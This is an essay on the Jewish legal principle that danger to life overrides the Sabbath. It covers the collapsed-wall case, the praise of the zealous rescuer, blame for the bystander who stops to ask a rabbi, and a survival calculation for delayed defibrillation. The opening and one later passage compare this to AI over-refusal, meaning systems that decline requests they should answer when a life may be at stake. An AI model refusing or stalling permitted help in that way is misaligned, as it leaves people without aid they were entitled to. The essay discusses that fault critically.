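# Hesitation in saving life and the refusal of life-saving treatment in Jewish law, with a comparison to AI over-refusal

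## The Sabbath and the rule that danger to life overrides it

Jewish law, or Halakha, forbids many kinds of work on the Sabbath, the weekly day of rest that runs from sunset on Friday to nightfall on Saturday. It suspends that prohibition, and almost every other religious duty, when a human life may be in danger. The Hebrew term *pikuach nefesh* means both saving a life and the rule that puts it first. Rabbis have written about the rule for some two thousand years, and much of their writing concerns the people who have to apply it: the bystander who starts digging for a buried person, the bystander who first goes to ask whether he may dig, the rabbi he asks, and the patient who would rather die than have anyone break the Sabbath for him. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem called over-refusal, in which an AI system refuses a request it should have answered, and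 this matters most when the person asking may be dying.

### What the Sabbath forbids

The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic code (about 200 CE), lists thirty-nine forbidden labors. The list in Posen Library's *The Thirty-Nine Acts of Labor Prohibited on the Sabbath* includes sowing, plowing, reaping, baking, weaving, writing two letters, building, tearing down, putting out a fire, lighting one, striking with a hammer, and carrying something from one domain to another. The rabbis traced these labors to the work of building the biblical sanctuary rather than to the effort involved, so a person may drag a heavy bench across a floor but may not strike a match. They then added other prohibitions as a margin of safety. One forbids taking medicine for minor complaints because, as a note in the Soncino Babylonian Talmud's *Yoma* explains, people who prepare medicines may end up grinding spices, and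 grinding is on the list. A rescue can hardly avoid forbidden labor, since heating water means lighting a fire, and so does driving to a hospital, because the engine burns fuel.

The biblical penalty for working on the Sabbath is death. In Exodus 31, as translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the person who profanes the day "shall be put to death" and the person who works on it "shall be cut off from among his kin". Moses Maimonides (1138–1204), a jurist and physician in Egypt known as Rambam, set out the penalties in *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath.1*. Someone who worked willingly and knowingly incurred *karet*, being "cut off", which the rabbis understood as an early death and the loss of the world to come. If witnesses had warned the offender beforehand, the court could order stoning. Someone who broke the Sabbath without realizing it owed a sin offering. The penalty for breaking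 one of the added rabbinic rules was a flogging.

A good motive does not by itself excuse breaking the Sabbath. Rambam holds a person liable for putting out a burning coal in the street, even if they do it only to keep passers-by from getting hurt. Other medieval authorities, whom later codes follow, count this as only a rabbinic offence and make an exception for danger to the public.

Jewish courts stopped carrying out such executions in antiquity, but Jewish law still treated breaking the Sabbath as a grave offence. Peninei Halakha's *One Who Desecrates Shabbat Disaffiliates Himself from the Jewish People*, a chapter in a modern Orthodox code, quotes Rambam's ruling that a Jew who breaks the Sabbath in public is like an idolater. Such a person does not count toward a prayer quorum, and other Jews may not drink wine that he has touched. Several modern authorities apply this only to people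 who act out of spite, since so many Jews do not keep the Sabbath, while others still apply it in full. The comparison with idolatry makes the override more surprising. Idolatry is one of three offences, along with murder and certain sexual acts, that a Jew may not commit even to stay alive, yet danger to life overrides the Sabbath.

### The rule and the collapsed wall

Jews were setting the Sabbath aside for danger to life well before the rabbis wrote the rule down. In 167 BCE Mattathias, who led the revolt against the Seleucid king, allowed his followers to defend themselves on the Sabbath. The Mishnah states the rule among medical cases in its tractate on the fast of Yom Kippur (8:6 in Posen Library's *Mishnah Yoma*). Someone seized by ravenous hunger may be given even impure food until "his eyes light up". Someone bitten by a mad dog may not be given a lobe of the dog's liver, though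 Rabbi Matthia ben Heresh permits it. He also permits putting medicine into a sore throat on the Sabbath, because "every potential danger to human life overrides the Sabbath".

The rabbis disagreed about the liver's medical value, not about the principle. According to a note to the Jerusalem Talmud on Sefaria, the majority did not recognize the liver as a treatment, while Matthia thought it worked. Rabbis in the Babylonian Talmud later wondered whether his colleagues had also opposed the throat medicine. Rav Ashi thought they had not, because if they had objected to both, the Mishnah would have put the two cases side by side and recorded the objection after them.

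The next paragraph, 8:7, has the case that later writers return to most. A wall or a heap of rubble comes down on the Sabbath, and nobody knows whether someone is under it, whether he is still alive, or whether he is a Jew. People dig anyway. If they find him alive, they keep digging, and if he is dead, they leave the body until the Sabbath is over. Rabbi Eliezer Melamed points out in *Peninei Halakha* that *pikuach nefesh* got its name from this clearing of rubble. The commentary accompanying the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Mishnah Yoma 8:5*, which uses another numbering, draws the lesson that people act on a possible danger to life as if it were certain.

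The rabbis of the Talmud also discussed how much of an unresponsive body the diggers must uncover before they give up. Most said as far as the nose, because breath is the sign of life, and some said as far as the heart. If the first people they reach are dead, they may not assume that those lower down are dead too, because once the upper victims had died and the lower ones were still alive. Rambam rules in *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath.2* that the diggers must bring out even a man whom the stones have crushed past all hope of recovery, for whatever time he has left.

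The rule also applies when waiting would mean breaking fewer Sabbaths. Suppose doctors decide on a Sabbath that a patient needs eight days of treatment. Starting at once would mean breaking two Sabbaths, while waiting until evening would mean breaking only the second. Rav, a third-century teacher in Babylonia, took the Mishnah's general wording to mean that the household must not wait. Rambam adds that people may break a hundred Sabbaths for one patient if the danger lasts. If two physicians disagree about whether the treatment is necessary, the household goes ahead with it.

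Not every possible remedy justifies breaking the Sabbath. Peninei Halakha's *The Principles of Piku’aĥ Nefesh (Saving a Life)* permits breaking it to fetch a drug that helps only a small percentage of patients, or an experimental drug that may do nothing, but not to fetch a drug when nobody has a substantive reason to think it works.

The classical override did not extend to the life of an idolater, as Posen Library notes, so it mattered whether the person under the wall might be a Jew. Rambam did not permit breaking the Sabbath even for a woman in labor from a non-Jewish family that had formally accepted the basic moral laws. Later authorities let doctors treat non-Jews on the Sabbath where refusing would cause hostility, at first only if the treatment involved no labor that the Bible itself forbids. Orthodox doctors today treat patients of any religion on the Sabbath, though rabbis still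 disagree about why this is permitted.

A more technical dispute is whether danger to life suspends the Sabbath prohibition or removes it entirely for that patient. Rambam calls the Sabbath "suspended", which suggests that the prohibition remains in the background. Solomon ibn Adret, a thirteenth-century rabbi in Barcelona, showed the difference with a patient who needs meat when the only meat in the house is non-kosher. If danger only suspends the Sabbath, the patient should eat the non-kosher meat; if danger removes it, someone should slaughter a kosher animal, which is normally a grave Sabbath offence. The standard code, the *Shulchan Arukh*, rules that someone should slaughter the animal. Many who hold the "suspended" view still tell rescuers to keep the violation small wherever this adds no risk. That advice is sensible, but it gives a scrupulous rescuer something to worry about during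 an emergency.

### Why a life outweighs the Sabbath

The Mishnah gives no biblical verse for the rule, and the Babylonian Talmud collects the rabbis' attempts to find one (Yoma 85a–b). Ishmael, Akiva and Eleazar ben Azariah, teachers of the early second century, were on a journey when someone asked them how we know that danger to life suspends the Sabbath. Ishmael argued from the burglar. A householder may kill an intruder who may have come only for money, and if a doubtful threat can justify bloodshed, it can surely justify Sabbath work. Akiva argued from a priest who may have evidence to save a condemned man. The court can take him away from the Temple service, which itself overrides the Sabbath, so saving a life must override the Sabbath too. Eleazar argued that circumcision involves only one of the body's 248 parts and is performed on the Sabbath, so saving the whole body must have a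 stronger claim.

The two answers people quote today came from others. Rabbi Simeon ben Menasya said, "Profane for his sake one Sabbath, so that he may keep many Sabbaths." Samuel, a Babylonian teacher of the third century, said he could have given the travelers a better answer. He cited Leviticus 18:5, where a person is to "live by" God's laws, and added that the person is not to die because of them.

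Raba, a century later, thought that only Samuel's proof could not be refuted. The others, he said, apply only to certain danger. A burglar knows that the owner will resist and comes prepared to kill, so the threat is not really doubtful. The court can send a couple of scholars to check whether the priest's evidence has any substance before it interrupts him. But the Mishnah's rule also covers doubtful danger, since it has people dig for someone who may not be there. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, explained that Samuel's verse covers such cases because, if people are to live by the commandments, keeping one should not expose them even to a possible death.

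Another weakness of Simeon's argument is that it justifies breaking the Sabbath by the Sabbaths to come, which the crushed man under the wall will not live to see. A note to Rambam's ruling therefore calls the saying legally inexact, since the duty to save life holds for anyone still alive. The saying survives in both Talmuds, understandably, because it lets a devout person break the Sabbath out of loyalty to the Sabbath. Accepting Samuel's verse requires a larger change of view. Rambam concluded that the laws of the Torah bring "mercy, kindness, and peace to the world", and he attacked the unbelievers who called saving life on the Sabbath a forbidden violation. The notes identify them as Sadducees and Karaites, groups that rejected the rabbis' oral tradition.

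The argument so far permits saving a life, and the obligation to do so comes from Leviticus 19:16, "You shall not stand idly by the blood of another." The rabbis in Sanhedrin 73a (Babylonian Talmud, Sefaria) derive from this verse that anyone who sees a person drowning, being mauled by a wild animal, or under attack by bandits must save him. Someone then objects that the verse is redundant, because Deuteronomy already obliges people to return lost property, and the rabbis had extended this to returning a person's own body to him, that is, to saving his life. The answer is that the law of lost property would require a bystander to help only in person, while the verse in Leviticus requires him to hire others as well. If he does not, he has broken a biblical prohibition.

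### The works in which the law developed

Rabbis argue from older works and cite the same ones repeatedly. Judah the Patriarch compiled the Mishnah in Galilee around 200 CE. The Tosefta, a companion collection from the third century, follows the Mishnah's order and includes much that Judah left out. Scholars in Galilee finished the Jerusalem Talmud, a commentary on the Mishnah, around 400. Scholars in Babylonia, now Iraq, completed a longer commentary, the Babylonian Talmud, between about 500 and 600. Where the two conflict, later authorities usually follow the Babylonian. A *baraita* is a teaching from the period of the Mishnah and Tosefta that the Talmud quotes but the Mishnah does not include.

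The Talmuds record arguments, often without a verdict, so codes became necessary. Rambam's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath*, from about 1176 to 1178, is part of the first code to cover all of Jewish law. Nachmanides (1194–1270), known as Ramban (not to be confused with Rambam), was a Catalan rabbi and physician who wrote at length on illness and death. David ibn Zimra (about 1479–1573), known as Radbaz, led the Jews of Egypt and wrote a vast number of responsa, which are a rabbi's written answers to legal questions. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Arukh*, first printed in 1565, became the standard code, and around 1570 Moses Isserles of Kraków, known as Rema, added glosses with the practice of central and eastern European Jews. Between 1884 and 1907, Israel Meir Kagan published the *Mishnah Berurah*, a commentary on the part of Karo's code that covers daily life and the Sabbath. Many Orthodox Jews still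 consult it first. The case of the collapsed wall recurs throughout this tradition, from the Mishnah through both Talmuds and Rambam to section 329 of the *Shulchan Arukh*.

### Three questions

May the neighbors break the Sabbath to dig? For anyone who accepts the rabbinic tradition the answer has been yes since the Mishnah.

The permission alone does not settle how fast the rescuers must start or whether one of them may first go and ask a rabbi. A careful person can accept the rule completely and still be unsure whether it covers a particular heap of stones. A baraita about four rescues praises the people who act without asking, which suggests that the rabbis did not consider asking first the responsible thing to do, even though it can look that way.

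The person under the stones may be conscious and may ask the bystanders to leave him there until nightfall. Leviticus 19:16 binds only the bystanders. "Live by them" might mean that he has to let them dig, or only that the law does not require him to die. The rabbis' praise and blame, and most of their disagreement, concern how quickly to act and whether a person may decline to be saved.

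## Praise for the rescuer who acts at once

The baraita about the four rescues is on page 84b of the tractate Yoma, shortly before the rabbis ask for the source of the rule about danger to life. It opens with the general statement that people clear away rubble to save a life on the Sabbath, that whoever is zealous about it deserves praise, and that nobody needs permission from a court. Four examples follow, each ending with the same praise and the same remark about the court, so both appear five times in a few lines. The Hebrew word for the person praised is *zariz*, the zealous one. The Soncino Babylonian Talmud translates it as "eager", and Sefaria's *The Imperative to Save Life* as "vigilant".

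### The four rescues

Someone sees a child fall into the sea, spreads a fishing net and pulls the child out. The net also catches fish, and trapping animals is one of the thirty-nine labors forbidden on the Sabbath.

In the next case, a child falls into a pit. The rescuer breaks away part of the side to lift him out, which leaves a step in the earth. Making a step is ordinarily forbidden as building work, and this one will be useful to anyone who uses the pit during the week.

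In the third case, a door locks with a small child behind it. The rescuer smashes the door, although tearing things down is also forbidden on the Sabbath, and he is left with a supply of boards. In Sefaria's text, he even intends to break the door into boards for later use. Neither the text Nachmanides quotes nor Rambam mentions this intention.

The last case is a fire, which people may put out or hold back with a barrier. Sefaria's translator explains the barrier as a row of metal or clay vessels full of water. The side benefit is harder to identify here because the Aramaic phrase is obscure. On one reading, the rescuer beats the flames down to coals, which he can cook on after the Sabbath. In Rambam's version, he treads out a usable path while fighting the fire. Rambam also adds a person in the building who may burn, whom the baraita does not mention, since the override depends on danger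 to a life.

According to the notes on Rambam's code, the four cases show that a person may do what saves a life even if he profits from it. Without this assurance, a scrupulous rescuer might lose time looking for a way to reach the child that brought him no fish, or wondering whether he was using the child as an excuse to fish. Rambam ends the list by extending the rule about the court to every case in which a life is in danger.

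### From the sea to the locked door

The baraita gives several examples of danger to life overriding the Sabbath. In the Soncino Babylonian Talmud, the rabbis ask why one example would not be enough, and they answer that each case rules out a different reason for waiting.

The baraita needs all three cases, the sea, the pit and the locked door, to show that the rescuer need not ask the court first in any of them. If it gave only the sea, people might think the rescuer skips the court because the water would carry the child off in the meantime. A child in a pit stays where he is, so there might seem to be time to ask. If it gave only the sea and the pit, people might think the rescuer hurries because the child is terrified. An adult can keep a child behind a locked door amused by sitting outside and rattling nuts, so people might think the rescuer should ask first in that case.

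The man with the nuts has found a kind way to look after the child without breaking the Sabbath, but the rabbis still want the door broken down. Rambam explains that the child may take fright and die. A note in the Soncino Babylonian Talmud adds that something inside the room may endanger him. The nuts help only while they hold the child's attention, and the man outside cannot see what else is in the room.

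The case of the fire also extends the rule. The rabbis explain that people may fight a fire to protect a neighboring courtyard that the flames have not yet reached.

My Jewish Learning's *Yoma 84*, a short commentary from 2021, describes the sequence as a descent from the sea, an obvious threat to life, through a situation frightening enough to feel like one, to the door, where the child is probably safe but still at some risk. It describes the cases well, but its conclusion that people's well-being always matters more than the Sabbath goes too far. Notes to Rambam's code cite the *Shulchan Arukh* for the rule that disquiet and pain alone do not justify breaking the Sabbath, and Rambam himself has a non-Jew do any forbidden labor for a patient who is seriously ill but in no danger.

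The praise for speed is worded the same way for the locked door as for the sea, although one might expect the praise to be weaker for the door and a sensible person to send someone to the court.

### What counts as zeal

The zealous one (*zariz*) is a person who has reason to think a life may be in danger and begins the rescue without waiting for anything it does not need, such as permission. Rambam replaces *zariz* with a plainer phrase, "whoever acts first" to save a life.

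Promptness is required of everyone, as well as praised. Rambam writes that it is "forbidden to hesitate" before breaking the Sabbath for a dangerously ill person, and he uses the same Hebrew verb for people who could relieve a besieged town but are thinking of waiting until Saturday night to set out. The Jerusalem Talmud says more harshly that the one who asks sheds blood.

The rescuer also need not wait for a firm diagnosis. Rambam rules that people should treat any wound inside the body, from the lips inward, before a physician has assessed it, and he applies the same rule to a wound on the back of the hand or foot. When they need a physician, they may rely on the local one. Yosef Kapach, a twentieth-century editor of Rambam, took this to mean that nobody has to send for a greater expert from further away.

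Nachmanides applied the idea outside the Sabbath laws. His discussion of danger to life (available on Sefaria) includes a Talmudic story about three rabbis sitting at the gate of the Persian king. The rabbis believed that smelling strong food without tasting it could endanger a person. When the king's steward passed by with food, Rav Ashi saw his companion Mar Zutra turn pale, so he put a finger into the king's dish and pushed some of the food into Mar Zutra's mouth. When the rabbis asked him why he had relied on a miracle, he answered that he had seen the demon of leprosy hovering over his friend. Nachmanides drew from the story the medical rule that pallor is a sign of danger.

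Rav Ashi was zealous rather than reckless because he had a sign to act on, even if the diagnosis looks poor today. A reckless person breaks the Sabbath without such a reason, or after learning that there is no danger. Nachmanides allowed immediate treatment of an internal wound only while people are unsure how serious it is. Once they know it is not dangerous, or a physician tells them so, a Jew may not break the Sabbath to treat it.

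Haste also differs from zeal, and the rabbis describe a case of it on the next page. A man's relative lies dead in a burning house on the Sabbath. The man may move as fast as any rescuer, but he is acting out of grief and there is nobody left to save. Most rabbis would not let him carry the body out. Judah ben Lakish would, to keep the man's haste from doing more harm, because someone in that state who is forbidden to save his dead will end up putting out the fire.

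A rescuer who acts at once can still take care over how they break the Sabbath. If nobody crushed cumin on Friday for a baby's circumcision wound, someone chews it on the Sabbath instead of grinding it. A friend who brings oil to a woman in labor carries it in her palm or hair, or in a vessel if those will not hold enough. Nachmanides, in Sefaria's translation, approves of such departures from the normal method "on condition that this does not delay the patient's needs at all".

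### Waiting to see whether less will do

People are most tempted to be cautious when a smaller breach of the Sabbath might be enough. Just before the four rescues, the rabbis quote another baraita, which allows people to heat water for a sick person to drink or to refresh him, and forbids them to wait in the hope that he will recover without it.

Nachmanides imagines a patient for whom the experts have ordered hot water to drink and then more to wash in. The household could heat the drinking water first and avoid a second breach of the Sabbath if he improves. Nachmanides forbids this and requires them to prepare everything at once so that the recovery is not delayed. He gives the reason repeated in the four rescues, that the zealous one deserves praise. The washing is part of the cure, since the Hebrew word he uses for it means recovery. Sefaria's English translates the word as "comfort",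 which makes the ruling sound more indulgent than it is.

Nachmanides does not allow the household to delay treatment for the sake of the Sabbath, even for the time it would take to find out whether the drink had worked. Their plan is not foolish, since it might well spare them an offence that the Bible punishes with death, and the patient would lose only that time.

The rabbis reject the same trade-off on a larger scale when they require the eight-day treatment to begin on the Sabbath itself, although waiting until nightfall would delay it by a day at most. The notes to Rambam's code cite Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812), the author of a later code, who says this applies even if the patient is not at risk of dying that day, as long as he may die later because the treatment began late.

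Nachmanides also had to explain a ruling that seems to favor starting small. A pregnant woman who is fasting on Yom Kippur smells pork and craves it, which the rabbis considered dangerous. Someone dips a skewer in the gravy and lets her taste that first, and she gets the fat itself only if the taste does not settle her. Nachmanides explained that nobody can tell in advance whether a taste will satisfy a craving. When physicians can judge what a patient needs, the patient gets the full amount they prescribe from the start. On this reading, the woman tastes the gravy first to find out what she needs, which the household with the water already knows in its own case.

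He did allow one way to reduce the offence. On Yom Kippur he would feed a sick person repeated small portions, each below the amount that carries a penalty, unless the patient needed a full amount at once. The patient would still eat everything he needed, so the smaller portions would do him no harm.

### Ten figs for one patient

Zealous rescuers who do not wait for one another will sometimes duplicate each other's work. The rabbis discuss such a case in another tractate, as *Menachot 64*, a page on the Talmud-study site Hadran, describes. Physicians say that a dangerously ill man needs one fig. Ten people run out, and each cuts a fig and brings it to him. Rabba, a Babylonian teacher of the early fourth century, ruled that all ten are exempt from any penalty, even if they arrive one after another and the patient has already recovered on the first fig.

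The rabbis come to the case of the figs through a question about the Temple. If a man slaughters two communal sin offerings on a Sabbath festival that requires only one, he is liable for the second because the Temple service did not need it. Nine of the figs were also unnecessary, yet nobody is liable for them.

The ten are treated more generously than those in the Temple case both because they are saving a life and because of what they know. The *Mishnah Berurah*, according to the notes to Rambam, explains that none of the ten knows about the others, or else each thinks he may get there first. Rambam himself explains that all ten "had license" to bring the figs. A runner's permission therefore depends on the situation when he set out, and the patient's quick recovery does not cancel it.

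In the *Shulchan Arukh* (Orach Chayim 328:15), Joseph Karo went beyond exempting the ten and wrote that they all receive a good reward from God, including the nine whose figs nobody needed. This makes practical sense, because if the nine latecomers owed a sin offering, people would learn to check whether someone else was already on the way before running to help, and the patient might get no fig.

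The rules are stricter for a single person choosing what to cut. Suppose the patient needs two figs, and the tree has two single figs on separate stems and a cluster of three on one stem. Rava (Raba in the Soncino translation) asked which to take. The answer was the cluster, despite the extra fig, because it takes one cut instead of two. Moses Isserles added that the rescuer should skip the comparison if it causes any delay or difficulty.

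### The man who was fishing

In the baraita, the rescuer casts his net for the child, and any fish he catches are incidental. A man who wants the fish is harder to judge. Hadran's page records a dispute about him between Rabba and Rava, and Rambam later ruled on it. The verdict depends on what the man had heard, what he meant to catch and what he caught.

| What he had heard | What he meant to catch | What came up | Ruling |
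|---|---|---|---|
| A child is drowning | The child | Only fish | Exempt |
| A child is drowning | Fish | Only fish | Liable |
| A child is drowning | Fish | Fish and the child | Rabba exempts him, Rava holds him liable |
| Nothing | Fish | Fish and the child | Rambam exempts him |

In the first case Rambam calls the man "absolutely" free of liability. The *Lechem Mishneh*, a commentary on his code, takes the extra word as encouragement to cast nets for a drowning child even though they may bring up only fish.

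The rabbis preserved two explanations of Rabba's leniency in the third case. According to the first, Rabba exempts the man only because he had heard about the child, so we can assume he had the child in mind as well as the fish. According to the second, Rabba looks at what the man did and Rava at what he intended, and whether the man had heard about the child makes no difference. Rambam follows the second explanation, so he exempts even a fisherman who did not know that anyone was drowning.

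This fisherman saved a life, but he is not a zealous rescuer, because he was trying to catch fish. Rambam says only that he is exempt. Elsewhere in the code, Rambam describes him as someone who did not realize that it was the Sabbath or that fishing was forbidden, so the exemption is from a sin offering. The *Or Sameach*, another commentary on the code, would still have him flogged for rebelliousness because he set out to do something forbidden.

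Wanting the fish as well is no obstacle for a man who does mean to save the child. The notes to Rambam cite a passage of the Jerusalem Talmud that exempts a rescuer who intends to bring up both together. Karo applied the praise to this case, writing that the zealous one deserves it even if he gains a catch of fish by the rescue (Orach Chayim 328:13).

Commentators have had the same argument about the man who breaks down a door to save a child. The *Lechem Mishneh* points out that Rambam reworded the Talmud's line so that the man does not want the wood. Kapach disagreed, since Rambam exempts the fisherman who wanted his fish and would presumably exempt the man who wanted the boards too. Kapach's reading fits better with the rest of the law. If wanting the boards counted against the rescuer, he would have a reason to examine his motives while the child was still trapped.

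## Blame for the one who asks and for the one who is asked

In the Jerusalem Talmud (Yoma 8:5), the rabbis also judge the bystander who goes off to ask whether he may help. They say that the zealous one is praiseworthy, the one who is asked (*nish'al*) is blameworthy, and the one who asks (*sho'el*) sheds blood. The baraita of the four rescues contains the same praise but neither of the other two judgments.

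It is easier to see why someone who leaves a dying man to consult a rabbi might deserve blame than why the rabbi might, since the rabbi has only been asked a question.

### The scribe and the corrector

Later authorities quote the line in this form, but the only complete manuscript of the Jerusalem Talmud originally had different wording. Its scribe, Yehiel ben Yekutiel ha-Rofe ("the physician"), copied it in 1289, most probably in Rome. He wrote that the one who decides is praiseworthy, the one who is asked must be ready, and the one who asks sheds blood. A corrector replaced the first two clauses with the familiar ones. According to Leiden Special Collections Blog's *The Jerusalem Talmud*, the printer Daniel Bomberg used this two-volume manuscript for the first edition, which appeared in Venice in 1523–24.

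Heinrich Guggenheimer, whose translation and notes appear on Sefaria, explained the scribe's version. He took "the one who decides" to be a rabbi who has decided in advance to tell his congregation to act at once when a life is in danger. If someone asks him anyway, he must have his instructions ready and give them without hesitating. Guggenheimer thought the corrector had not understood this and had borrowed from the Babylonian Talmud. The corrector made other changes of this kind. A few lines earlier, Yehiel had written that a rabid dog keeps its mouth closed, and the corrector changed "closed" to "open", as in the Babylonian text.

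The Babylonian Talmud can explain only half of the correction, though. Its baraita praises the zealous one but never mentions the one who is asked, so the corrector must have found "blameworthy" somewhere else. In his discussion of danger to life, also on Sefaria, Nachmanides quotes the line from the Jerusalem Talmud in its familiar form, including "blameworthy". He died in 1270, nineteen years before Yehiel finished his copy, so the familiar wording is older than the manuscript unless a later copyist changed the quotation.

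Yehiel may have misread the text he was copying. The Hebrew words for "the one who decides" (*ha-dayyan*, ordinarily "the judge") and "the zealous one" (*ha-zariz*) both have five letters, some of them similar in shape, although the words for "ready" and "blameworthy" look little alike. He had reason to distrust his source, because Jews studied and copied the Jerusalem Talmud less than the Babylonian, which left its wording less certain (Meir, 2022, *How the Advent of the Printing Press Changed the Jewish Idea*). He expressed this worry in a note at the end of the manuscript.

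There are still reasons to favor his wording. Copyists more often turn a strange phrase into a familiar one than the reverse, and his version avoids the puzzle of why a rabbi deserves blame for being asked. The evidence does not settle which wording came first, but the difference matters little in practice, because in both versions the asker sheds blood and the rabbi has to do his thinking before the emergency.

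### What the rabbi did wrong

The usual explanation of the familiar text is that the rabbi should have taught the public beforehand. The Talmud-study site dafyomi.co.il includes this in its translation, where people despise the sage for not having taught them that even a possible danger to life overrides the Sabbath. A note to the English text of Nachmanides gives the same reason. On this view, the question itself is evidence that the rabbi failed to teach, because a congregation that knew the law would not need to ask.

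Guggenheimer offered another explanation in case the corrector's text is right. On this reading, the rabbi is to blame if he does not cut the questioner short and send him off to help. A rabbi who opens a book, or wants to hear more about the patient's symptoms, adds his own delay to the one the questioner has already caused.

Guggenheimer's explanation is fairer to a rabbi who has taught the law every year and is still asked by a visitor who missed the sermon. But the line does not mention a slow or long-winded answer. It blames the rabbi for being asked, which a failure to teach explains better. The two explanations do not conflict, since a rabbi could be at fault in both ways.

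Blaming the teacher for failing to teach is also fairer to the asker, who may be a conscientious man who has heard all his life how serious it is to break the Sabbath but has never heard about the exception. His ignorance is largely his teacher's fault. The rabbis still judged the asker more harshly, presumably because he is the one who can see the patient.

The rabbis also held other officials responsible for deaths they could have prevented by working in advance. Sefaria's *How Much Are We Required to Give Up to Save Lives?* includes a Talmudic passage about agents of the court who are responsible for repairing roads and public places. If they neglect the repairs and someone dies as a result, then according to Scripture it is as though they had shed the blood themselves. The agents may be miles away when the accident happens, like the rabbi who is at home when the wall comes down.

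### From the Talmud into the codes

Joseph Karo included only part of the line in the *Shulchan Arukh*. In Orach Chayim 328:2 he wrote that it is a commandment to break the Sabbath for someone with a dangerous illness, that the zealous one is praiseworthy and that the one who asks sheds blood. He left out the blame for the one who is asked, so a reader who knew only his code would think the whole fault lay with the layman.

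Two later authorities again blame the rabbi who is asked. Shneur Zalman of Liadi, in *The Laws Governing [Care for] the Sick on Shabbos*, repeats Karo's ruling and adds that the rabbi is dishonored, because he should have taught in public that breaking the Sabbath is permitted. This addition made one scholar's explanation of a puzzling clause part of a code of law.

Israel Meir Kagan made the duty explicit in the *Mishnah Berurah* (328:6). He explained that the charge of bloodshed is based on the harm that delay may do to the patient. Rabbi Spira writes on the blog Daat Torah that, in practice, a scholar must publicize the laws of saving life ahead of time so that the community will respond quickly when needed.

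Spira took this as an instruction to himself and cited it as his reason for arguing in public that doctors must treat brain-dead patients on the Sabbath, a conclusion that other rabbis dispute. His essay also points to a difficulty with the duty. It is straightforward to teach people to dig for a man under a wall, because no rabbi disagrees, but where the authorities are divided, a congregation may hear conflicting sermons and be less sure what to do than before.

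The duty falls on the person who will later be asked, much as an AI developer decides in advance how a system will respond to an emergency. A rabbi has time to consult books and colleagues on a weekday, but not once the bystander arrives. By then, even his best answer is something the bystander should already have known.

### An answer that changes nothing

The argument against asking "May I break the Sabbath for him?" is that delay may kill the patient, and a question is worth a delay only if its answer could change what the asker does. The answer to this question is always yes, so the bystander should not ask it.

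The claim about delay holds even when the lost minutes are harmless, because a possible danger counts as much as a certain one. Most people who collapse at a dinner table have fainted and will be fine in a few minutes, but a bystander cannot tell who has only fainted.

This is also why the answer is always yes, as it is for diggers who do not know whether anyone is under the rubble. The concern does have to be significant. Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli scholar, points out in a lecture (Abraham, in *Tractate Shabbat, Chapter One*) that anyone who goes down to the street might be run over, and that such a remote possibility does not count as danger to life. But a bystander worried enough to run for a rabbi has usually passed that threshold.

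Suppose the rabbi is at home and answers immediately. If he says yes, the bystander goes back and does what he could have done before he left. If the rabbi says no, he is mistaken, and the patient may die. So even apart from the delay, asking cannot improve the bystander's decision and could make it worse.

Nachmanides reasoned similarly about medical opinions. If two doctors think a patient needs to eat on Yom Kippur, the household feeds him even if a hundred others disagree. Other authorities followed the majority, as a court does. Nachmanides replied that a court needs every judge's opinion to rule, whereas two doctors are enough to establish that a life may be in danger, so he treated the remaining opinions as though they did not exist.

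Asking gives the bystander reassurance and someone to share the responsibility if he turns out to have broken the Sabbath for nothing. A person who believes that the offence once carried the death penalty will want both very much. But the delay puts the patient at greater risk. A rabbi can give people the same reassurance by teaching them the law before anyone needs help.

### Five minutes during a cardiac arrest

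Stopping to ask can be fatal in an emergency such as cardiac arrest. The heart stops pumping blood, and many victims need an electric shock from a defibrillator to restore its rhythm. The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for every minute before the shock if nobody gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which consists mainly of pressing hard on the chest.

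Suppose a man collapses in a synagogue on the Sabbath. There is a defibrillator on the wall, and an immediate shock would give him a 50 percent chance of living. The only other person present is unsure whether he may switch on an electrical device, and he spends five minutes finding the rabbi and coming back.

If each minute removes 7 percent of the man's remaining chance of survival, his chance after five minutes is 0.50 × 0.93⁵, or about 35 percent. At 10 percent a minute, it is 0.50 × 0.90⁵, or about 30 percent. Among a hundred such men, 15 to 20 would die because of the search. If the estimate instead means a loss of 7 to 10 percentage points a minute, the man's chance falls further, to between 0 and 15 percent.

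A second bystander could start CPR while the first one looks for the rabbi. The association estimates that the chance of survival then falls by about 3 to 4 percent a minute, so the man's chance after five minutes is between 41 and 43 percent. This is much better, but seven to nine more people in every hundred would still die because of the search.

The bystander may object that he did not know it was a cardiac arrest. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real and *L* is the chance of survival lost while he is away, the search lowers the chance of survival by *p* × *L* on average. If only one such collapse in ten is a cardiac arrest, *p* is 0.1. With *L* between 0.15 and 0.20, the average loss is 0.015 to 0.02, or 15 to 20 deaths in every thousand collapses.

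Searching for a rabbi would not have prevented the unnecessary Sabbath violations in the nine hundred cases where the man had only fainted, so those cases do not offset the deaths. The rabbi knows no more about the man's heart than the bystander does, and since the danger is possible, he has to permit breaking the Sabbath all thousand times.

The result holds only when the answer is predictable. If a rabbi could rightly say no in a large share of cases, his answer would have some value, and one would have to weigh that value against the delay.

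### Questions worth asking

If a doctor examines a patient and finds no danger, the doctor can rightly say no, because nobody may then break the Sabbath to treat the patient. *The Medical Cosmology of Halakha*, an academic study, tabulates whose judgment the *Shulchan Arukh* relies on for each kind of illness. For external wounds, the code relies on an expert, a physician or the patient. It requires no expert for internal wounds, the bite of a mad dog, a swallowed leech or a wound from an iron object.

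Shneur Zalman says that for an external wound, people should ask both the expert and the patient, and treat it if either thinks it could otherwise become life-threatening. If no doctor is available, they may rely on anyone who recognizes the illness and thinks treatment may be necessary, since everyone is "somewhat expert" in such things. A layperson's opinion does not count against an expert who says there is no need. Shneur Zalman also limits treatment to remedies that everyone knows to work or that an expert recommends, which is another reason to ask a doctor.

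Nachmanides describes a case in which one doctor says that a patient must eat on Yom Kippur, while a second doctor and the patient himself say that he need not. The patient keeps fasting, because one opinion does not outweigh two. If the household had stopped after asking the first doctor, he would have eaten. The second opinion changed what they did, which a rabbi's permission to save a life cannot do.

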